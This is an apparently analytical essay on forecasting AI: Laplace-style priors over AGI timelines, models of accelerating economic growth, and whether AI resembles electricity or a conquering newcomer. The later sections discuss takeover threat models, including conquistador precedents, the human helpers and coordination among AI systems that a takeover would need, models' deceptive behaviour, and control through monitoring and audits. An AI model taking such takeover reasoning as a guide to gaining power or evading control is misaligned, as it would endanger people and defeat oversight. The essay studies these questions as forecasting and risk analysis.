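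The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. At that rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as Davidson's baseline assumes. The 64 years without AGI then count as about 160 failed trials, and the 16 years to come contain about 40 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, twice the original figure. The extra future trials raise the forecast by more than the extra past failures lower it.

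Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone had used to develop an AI system. The price of computing had fallen about a hundred-billion-fold since 1956, and developers were spending more as well, so this adds even more trials. These were his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
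|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last row exaggerates how much the choice of trial matters. Its central and high figures give half their weight to a late start and also use rough estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution. Before Davidson added these, his central figure for computing power was about 10%.

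His overall estimate, which combined the three kinds of trial and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Allowing for impossibility means that a higher first-trial probability can produce a lower forecast. Suppose a forecaster counts calendar years and initially assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. If the first-trial probability is 1/50, the forecast for 2036 is 7.9%. If it is 1/10, the forecast is only 5.9%, because 64 years without AGI would be less likely if AGI were possible, so they raise the probability that it is impossible to 67%.

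Davidson set the weights in his overall estimate by intuition. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, contrasted mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers dig for them. Davidson's published summary lists the main inputs, but anyone who hears only the figure of 8% could easily think it was derived from the historical record alone.

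### Does a first trial make sense?

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, raised a more basic objection. The reader denied that AGI research has a clear first trial, or that each trial has the same chance of success. In the reader's view, the earliest attempts at an invention have practically no chance, and later ones do little better until the necessary knowledge and materials are in place, when success becomes almost inevitable.

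Another commenter offered the light bulb as a counterexample. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and any of them might have worked. The critic replied that Edison's tests were only the end of a much longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric bulb however hard they tried. Humphry Davy produced an early incandescent light at the start of the nineteenth century, and others designed dozens of bulbs before Edison made one cheap and durable enough to sell widely. A constant chance of success per trial may describe Edison's search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

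The guide's author answered that Davidson had relaxed the assumption and found that doing so made little difference. Davidson had built models in which AGI requires multiple steps, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises over time. He chose their inputs so that the chance of success within the first hundred years matched that in his original model. After about 50 years, the models' estimates of the chance of success in the next year were within a factor of two of each other. For 2021 to 2036, requiring two independent achievements raised the forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

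This answers the complaint about the early years, but it doesn't make the forecast suitable for someone who knows how far the research has got. The models agree because none of them includes information about how many steps are left. Davidson showed how much that information could matter. If researchers have failed at a single step for 64 years, Laplace's rule gives them a 20% chance of completing it by 2036. If exactly three independent steps remain, each with the same record of failure, the chance of completing all three is 0.8%. Evidence that the last step is nearly complete could move the forecast just as far in the other direction.

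Davidson expected other reasonable models to change his result by less than a factor of two, unless they were based on the assumption that AGI was unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. He thought that assumption would be unreasonable for someone deeply uncertain about AGI. But if the critic is right that inventions come quickly once their prerequisites are in place, forecasters should be looking for a period when AGI is unusually likely to arrive.

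### The same calculation at the end of 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 10/379, or about 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The denominator stays the same because each passing year moves from the remaining trials to the failures. The forecast therefore drops by about a quarter of a percentage point every year without AGI, whatever else happens in AI.

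Most of that drop is reasonable, since less time remains. The chance of AGI in a single year is a better test of the method, and it has fallen too, from 1/364 for 2021 to 1/370 for 2027. AI made its recent advances in software and mathematics during those six years, but the formula counts each of them as a failure, just as it does 1957.

Davidson deliberately left this kind of evidence out. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the time, people and computing power spent on AI, along with the news that AGI had not arrived, and asked what that person should believe. He meant the answer as a starting point, to be adjusted for what AI could do. In 2021 he thought the adjustment should lower the near-term forecast, because AI was still far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he doubted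 it would catch up within a few years. Assuming AGI would not arrive by 2025 reduced his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. AI's later progress in mathematics and software is a reason to adjust upwards instead.

His spending forecasts are also out of date. The largest AI system he knew of, OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million in computing, and his low estimate for the most expensive training run by 2036 was $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Yet even a version of the method based on computing power would count this burst of investment as a rapid series of failed trials, regardless of how much better the resulting models were.

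Davidson said that his method is of little use when better evidence is available. For example, it wouldn't help predict the release of the next iPhone if the date had been announced. AGI has no announced date, but forecasters can now measure how AI models perform from month to month, which is much better evidence than another year without AGI.

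## Economic growth seen over ten thousand years and over one hundred and fifty

The record of economic growth is mainly useful for judging what would happen after AGI arrives. Some forecasters define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as it does now. How believable such growth seems depends on how much of the past is used for comparison.

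Since 1870, output per person in the United States, which economists use to represent the richest economies, has grown by about 2% a year. If that continues, Americans in 2100 will be a little over four times as rich as they were in 2026. Over the longer record, however, growth has accelerated. The growth rate of total world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that extending this trend would put growth at 30% within a few decades, a rate at which the economy doubles every 2.6 years.

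The two records don't measure quite the same thing, because world output also rises when population grows or poorer countries catch up. But they still conflict, because output per person in the United States, Britain and France has also sped up over the longer run. A simple extrapolation of the long trend has already failed once. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time needed had shrunk by the same proportion for the third, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

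Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly rely on the shorter record. In a survey that Davidson discusses, their average forecast was for growth of 2.1% per person per year, and each thought there was at least a 90% chance that growth would average below 5%. The survey included growth data for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about earlier millennia. Davidson suspects that seeing the longer record would have made some of them less confident.

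### An equation for accelerating growth

One equation covers both steady and accelerating growth:

*g* = *s* · *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the economy, *g* is its yearly growth rate and *s* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *B* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If *B* is above 0, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage rate rises as the economy grows. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate.

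If *B* is above 0, the economy mathematically becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose *B* is 0.55 and the economy is growing by 3% a year. Each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13, the third 9 and the fourth 6. Each takes about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 61 years in total.

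The general formula takes a little calculus. The economy's yearly increase is its growth rate times its size, so d*y*/d*t* = *s* · *y*^(1+*B*). Solving this for an economy that starts at size *y*₀ gives:

*y*^(−*B*) = *y*₀^(−*B*) − *B* · *s* · *t*

The right-hand side shrinks steadily. When it reaches zero, *y* is infinite. That happens when *t* = *y*₀^(−*B*)/(*B* · *s*), and since the initial growth rate *g*₀ is *s* · *y*₀^*B*, the time to the blow-up is:

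*T* = 1/(*B* · *g*₀)

| *B* | Years to the blow-up, starting from 3% growth | Starting from 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 333 | 500 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 91 |
| 1 | 33 | 50 |

No real economy can become infinite, but the formula also shows when growth would become extreme. With *B* at 0.55 and growth starting at 3% a year, the rate reaches 30% about six years before the formula's output becomes infinite, when the economy is 66 times its original size.

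### Why a larger population might grow faster

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives a reason to expect *B* to be near 1. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. He also assumed that for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones, because population grew until food ran short again. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size.

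Kremer tested this against population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his main regression, each extra billion people added about 0.52 percentage points to yearly growth. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change.

For the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990, that regression gives a growth rate of 2.8% a year. With *B* at 1, the blow-up formula then gives an infinite population 36 years later, in 2026. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had reached the same year in 1960, when they predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. It was growing by only 1.8% a year in the 1980s, and in a fuller version of his model, growth slows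 because people eventually have fewer children as they become richer.

### Roodman's curve and its surprises

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is the most careful attempt to fit the equation to economic history. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, for four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at about $74 trillion. An exponential curve fits the series badly, but a curve with *B* at about 0.55 fits very well and reaches infinity in 2047.

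The year 2047 is 28 years after 2019, whereas the formula gave 61 years, or 2080, from a growth rate of 3%. For a curve with this *B* to blow up in 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year, and starting from that rate moves the blow-up to around 2070. The date therefore shifts by decades depending on whether a forecaster relies on the long-run curve or on actual growth.

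Roodman's model also allows for plagues, wars and lucky inventions by adding random shocks at every moment. Because the growth rate depends on the economy's size, a lucky century speeds up growth in the centuries after it, and a plague slows it down. In twenty simulated histories that all began in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the probability that the explosion never comes is almost zero.

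Those figures depend on the equation being right, and Roodman's own test casts doubt on it. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for later dates, each time including all the earlier data. Output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low at the last four dates, from 1990 on. If the model were right, its prediction errors would be scattered at random, but they came in runs. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

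The curve has some basis in economic theory. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which keeps growth steady. Roodman asked what happens if a society can invest in technology as it invests in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It then invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input, raising each from two to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

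Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, and that the human economy is less stable than decades of steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources to the model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed.

### Hanson's separate eras

Growth that a smooth curve fails to predict might have come in jumps. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides the past two million years into eras of exponential growth. Within each era the growth rate is constant (*B* is 0), and all the acceleration happens between eras, when a small, fast-growing sector becomes large enough to dominate the economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave rounded doubling times of 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

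On this reading, 150 years of steady growth are weak evidence against another jump in the growth rate, because the farming economy also grew fairly steadily for thousands of years until industry arrived.

A sum of four exponentials fitted Hanson's data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola, a smooth accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%. The comparison favors the exponentials because their sum has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each, far more than a hyperbola has. The eras are also less clear-cut than the rounded figures make them look. The sum needed an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred a version that allowed gradual transitions and needed only three eras, but in that version the industrial economy had an underlying doubling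 time of 6.3 years and would not become dominant until 2020.

Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. Farming made growth about 250 times as fast and industry about 60 times as fast, so he wrote in 2008 that the economy might soon take only a week to a month to double. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His shorter times are closer to the results of using 6.3 years instead. In the paper, his preferred version put the next doubling time at about two weeks, while the sum of exponentials gave a range from under three weeks to four years.

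His dates for the jump varied even more. The sum of exponentials has the industrial era ending in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era it is assumed to match in number of doublings. Hanson still concluded that a jump was likely within the next century. His method did well in one test. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. But the other version, fitted to the same early data, put the industrial era's takeover in 2060, 40 years later than with the full record.

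### Doubts about the early data

Both readings depend on estimates of ancient economic output, which nobody measured at the time. Researchers mostly infer it from ancient population, assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence and found very little support for a long acceleration before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

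The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of the essay, accepted this criticism and pointed out that a small error in the data would matter. Kremer's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies that population growth rose from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% a year after it. It is quite possible that the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, in which case growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

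Garfinkel also estimated *B* from population data up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which would mean steady growth, is well inside that range, and Roodman's 0.55, which would mean a long acceleration, is only just outside it. The early data can therefore barely distinguish between the two.

He thought it at least as plausible that the industrial revolution was a single break, in which some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback began. He gave several reasons:

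- Most of the key inventions came from Britain. China had around 30 times as many people but made little technological progress in the same period, which is odd if population drives invention.
- Countries of similar size can grow at very different rates. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so bad institutions can hold back growth whatever the population.
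- Before industry, people got nearly all their energy from plants, whether by eating them, burning them or feeding them to animals. Fossil fuels removed that limit.

Christiano replied that throwing out the unreliable figures leaves the data since 1500, which clearly show acceleration. Garfinkel answered that a single transition would have been under way in those centuries, so the data fit both theories. He seems right about that, but Christiano had a better point about the causes. A long list of differences between farming and industrial societies does not explain why those differences would all arise at once, and if they arose at different times, growth would have sped up gradually.

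Roodman objected that the essay mostly tested whether *B* was 1, when smaller positive values also lead to a blow-up, just later. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above 0 is the more important question. Roodman conceded that growth may speed up in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he noted that this doesn't make another jump unlikely, since extrapolating from Hanson's eras gives an even more abrupt one. Garfinkel agreed that someone who counts two past jumps and knows nothing else should give better than even odds of at least one more. Garfinkel's objections undermine any date projected from a smooth curve, but they are much weaker evidence that growth can't speed up again.

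### Why growth stopped speeding up

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Growth had slowed before, often because of wars and epidemics, but Kremer thought this slowdown was different in kind, since it came from rising incomes and falling birth rates.

Davidson explains growth over both time frames by a change in how output affected population. For most of the last ten thousand years, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest economies had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. The rest of the world followed later, so global population growth peaked in the 1960s. On this account, the last 150 years show growth without the feedback loop that operated for most of the longer period.

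Growth didn't stop when the loop broke, because the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons. But over about 80 years, exponential growth in the number of researchers produced only constant growth in output per person, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. As population growth slows further, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will output per person. Without a new source of researchers, the theory that explains ten thousand years of acceleration predicts near-stagnation.

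AI could be that source if it can replace people in both production and research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Davidson argues that since the old loop caused superexponential growth, the new one should too. He found that many models designed to explain steady modern growth also predict explosive growth (which he defines as more than 30% a year) once machines can substitute well enough for workers.

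The growing difficulty of finding new ideas could still stop the new loop from accelerating. Economists who study automated AI research measure this with *r*, the number of times the effective supply of AI research labour doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of progress makes the next one faster, much as growth speeds up when *B* is above 0. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If AI did all AI research, *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain. The same paper says that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to start this acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching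 that level.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that to keep such a loop going, AI has to become more efficient as well as more capable, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers. A fixed number of AI researchers, like a fixed human population, could not sustain exponential growth.

### The slowest tasks

Many economists doubt that faster research would lead to explosive growth, because an economy also depends on tasks that machines do badly. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, noted that farming and manufacturing have recently made astonishing advances in productivity. These advances barely show up in total growth because the two sectors are now small parts of rich economies. As some tasks become cheap, the remaining tasks make up more of the economy.

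Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same argument about AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises their finding that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in the chain of production. The result depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. In their model, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), tasks are poor substitutes, so an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

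To see how strong this limit is, suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over 90% of the work at almost no cost. If all workers move to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. If machines take over 99%, it can rise at most a hundredfold. Either limit rules out infinite growth, but a tenfold rise over 30 years is 8% a year, and a hundredfold rise is nearly 17% a year. Such bottlenecks could keep growth below Davidson's 30% and still allow a change as large as the industrial revolution.

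Researchers disagree about which tasks would be automated last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the last task left to people will be checking the work of machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI research could run short of data or computing power for experiments.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has given one of the lowest forecasts, that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. He expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked only ten years ahead. His forecast therefore can't be compared directly with Davidson's, which runs to 2100.

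There are two main replies to the bottleneck argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that labour became the bottleneck because machines have always needed people to work alongside them. AI that could do the labour itself would break that pattern, and the rewards for automating any remaining manual work would be enormous. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through tasks quickly enough. Neither reply shows that automation will be that fast or that complete. The long record of growth can't settle this, because throughout it people did the work that machines could not.

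### How much weight to give the long record

Smooth curves fitted to overlapping versions of the same history have reached infinity in 2004, 2026 and 2047. The first two dates have passed, and the third already requires far faster growth than the world has had. The historical record is much better evidence that growth rates can change than for any particular date. Christiano summarized his conclusion from it as "maybe, maybe not", and thought even that was an important correction for people who assume the future will resemble the recent past.

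Davidson would rely more on the last 150 years to forecast the near future, because the data are better and more recent. He would give the longer record more weight as forecasts reach further ahead. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of his 2021 work, he gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause explosive growth this century. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so, growing about 1.4% a year.

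The first of these figures depends on AI as well as on economics. Davidson had earlier used past technologies to estimate only about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, while a colleague estimated 80%. AI has advanced greatly since then, so anyone who still accepts his economic reasoning should now put the chance of explosive growth higher than he did.

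## Comparing AI with past technologies and with new species

Forecasters who expect AI to change the world slowly usually compare it with electricity or the computer. Those who fear losing control of AI often compare its arrival with that of humans among other animals, or of Spanish soldiers in Mexico. Electricity has no aims and people decided how to use it, whereas the soldiers pursued their own aims at the expense of the people they met. Anyone who picks one of these comparisons has taken a position on what AI is before looking at any evidence about how fast it spreads.

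### From invention to social change

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to have profound effects, but as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They divide the path from a new method to a changed society into stages. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure and its own speed limits, roughly as follows:

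| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
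| Diffusion | Use spreads and society adapts | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, illustrates the stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation) and the mass adoption of that tool by law firms (diffusion). A model's passing the bar exam is progress only at the first stage, since lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions.

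Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it first. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI's transformative effects will take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

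The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than people do, and there is no reason to think it always will. The disagreement also matters for other kinds of work, because if AI could learn a job from as little experience as a new employee needs, companies wouldn't need years of widespread use to make it good at it.

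### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*, electric motors supplied roughly 5% of factory power by 1900 and 50% by 1920, and the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain how factories gained from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved some energy but kept the same awkward layout. Owners gained more by giving machines their own motors and arranging them to suit the work. That often required a new building, and few owners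 wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

The economic historian Paul David told this story in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, making this one of the few cases in which later data supported an explanation of a new general-purpose technology based on an earlier one.

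Using the comparison with electricity to date AI's effects is harder. It took about 40 years to get from Edison's power station to the large productivity gains. Adding 40 years for AI gives 2062 if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or 2052 if it starts with the advances in neural networks of 2012. If the count for electricity starts instead with Michael Faraday's discovery of how to generate a current in 1831, the delay was about 90 years, and the matching date for AI depends on which invention is treated as equivalent to Faraday's discovery.

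It also matters which technology AI most resembles. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb made workplaces more productive, but once everyone had one, growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept prompting further inventions and so raised growth for longer. The microscope made research more efficient. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. A forecaster who compares AI to the microscope can expect a lasting rise in growth while still treating AI as a tool.

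### What the technology comparison implies about danger

If AI is like earlier technologies, its likely harms are accidents, misuse and greater inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it wherever it begins. Their model is computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were protecting. The precedent is encouraging, but those tools mostly found flaws for a person to exploit, whereas an AI agent can both find a flaw and exploit it.

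Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so a reader could accept their whole account and still think there was a 10% chance of catastrophe. They also say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project could not get a date from them, but guessed from this analogy that they had a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind.

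The word "normal" has caused some confusion. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the word doesn't fit a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They described their core claim as very weak. It is that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. Most of their critics could agree with that. The dispute is over two stronger claims, that the chain takes decades and that people will stay in control throughout.

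### What happened when more capable newcomers arrived

The comparison with new species starts with what happened to other animals after humans spread around the world. North America lost roughly 70% of its genera of large mammals, and South America and Australia lost more than 80%. Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Africa lost only about a fifth, and a common explanation is that its animals had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. On that explanation, outcomes differed even within this reference class, depending on how suddenly the newcomers arrived.

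These extinctions took centuries or millennia, but conquests of one people by another have been much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, collected three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its ruler that November. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, which gave Portugal a hold over much of the region's trade. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place and its technology is only somewhat better.

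Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. Afonso had no comparable advantage from disease, but he also exploited local rivalries. An AI system trying to seize power would presumably need human helpers too, and these cases suggest that a newcomer can find them.

All three examples are successes, so we can't tell from them how often such attempts work. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Kokotajlo claimed only that takeovers like these are possible, which such failures don't refute. But leaving them out would be a serious problem for anyone who used the conquests to estimate a probability.

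To apply any of this to AI, a forecaster has to assume three things:

1. AI systems will have goals of their own and act on them.
2. They will gain the kind of advantage that allowed the newcomers to win.
3. Nothing will bind them to human interests strongly enough to stop them.

### Do AI systems have goals of their own?

People design AI systems, train them largely on human writing, and keep the versions that behave well. Mammoths had no such influence over the people who hunted them. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett raises this objection in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He argues that aliens would come from somewhere else with aims unrelated to ours, whereas developers shape AI to do jobs in human society. Barnett accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea, but he thinks people keep offering analogies as arguments, which gives the impression of a detailed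 theory of how AI will behave when there is none.

Dogs have goals, and they live among people in enormous numbers without threatening to replace them, because people bred them for thousands of years to be easy to live with. If the reference class is "agents that people selected", AI looks fairly safe. But no dog is more capable than its owner at business or war. Agents that people selected and agents more capable than the incumbents have opposite records, and no past case belongs to both classes. John Venn described the same problem using the example of a consumptive Englishman, who belonged to two classes whose records supported opposite predictions.

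Selection is also less reliable than design. Developers reward behaviour, and a system can behave well in training for reasons they didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and regard it as an engineering problem to fix during development and use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that engineers may not be able to solve it. Dynamos did not deceive anyone and the Aztecs did not train the conquistadors, so neither comparison can settle the disagreement.

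### Would AI gain the advantage?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, and that people have gained power mainly through tools. They therefore expect people working with AI to become more powerful as AI improves, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than people using it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the history of chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued for years that such teams could beat the best computer. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor know this example, but think chess is unusual because it rewards speed of calculation. They say that in most real tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are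 already close to that limit. The paper's best counterexample is the prediction of protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. Researchers had evidently been far from the limit, even with computers to help them.

The conquests suggest that conquerors may not need an overwhelming advantage. But Cortés fought people who had no access to Spanish weapons, whereas many companies and governments will have AI at the same time. The comparison holds only if one AI system gets well ahead of the others, or if AI systems side with one another against people.

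### Could people keep AI under control?

Cortés is an awkward example for both camps, because he was himself supposed to be under control. The governor of Cuba appointed him, then grew suspicious and tried to cancel the expedition, but Cortés sailed anyway and conquered Mexico. The Spanish crown later gained control over him, put its own officials in charge of Mexico, and ruled it for three centuries.

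Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that keeping AI under control doesn't "even seem particularly hard". They mean control without alignment, which uses audits, monitoring and limited access to keep AI within bounds whether or not its goals match ours. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts they would work on AI much more capable than people. It compares the problem to espionage, in which an intelligence agency needs good passwords but also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy.

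### How the choice settles part of the answer

A forecaster could estimate the risk directly from each class. Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and humanity has survived them all. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 18 chance, or about 6%, that the next one will end humanity. For the new-species class, the share of large-mammal genera lost gives about 70% in North America and 20% in Africa.

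None of these figures is a sensible estimate for AI. The 6% is high because 16 cases are too few to establish that a risk is small. The same rule would need 998 harmless technologies to produce 0.1%. People who consider the danger from AI negligible must be relying on their understanding of how tools work, which applies only if AI remains a tool. The mammal figures apply only if AI becomes an independent rival. Most of the difference between the figures comes from the prior judgment about whether AI will be a tool or a rival.

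Each comparison also suggests a timescale. Electrification took decades, and people could see it happening and pass laws as they went, while Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in an afternoon. But the reference class doesn't determine the timescale, since the extinction of large mammals was far slower than the spread of electric motors. *AI is Not Normal Technology* likewise argues that change from AI could be slow and still be unlike any earlier change in technology.

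### What the evidence on adoption shows

Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that 39.4% of adults under 65 were using it within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the figure for personal computers three years after their introduction. By late 2025, 21% of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. If that share kept rising by five points a year, it would reach half of workers in about 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors reached half of factory power 38 years after Edison's power station opened.

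Those milestones are not equivalent, though. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, whereas a factory that ran on electric motors depended on them all day. Narayanan's talk put AI's share of American working hours at only 0.5% to 3.5% when 40% of adults used it. Chatbots can also be free to try, whereas personal computers were expensive.

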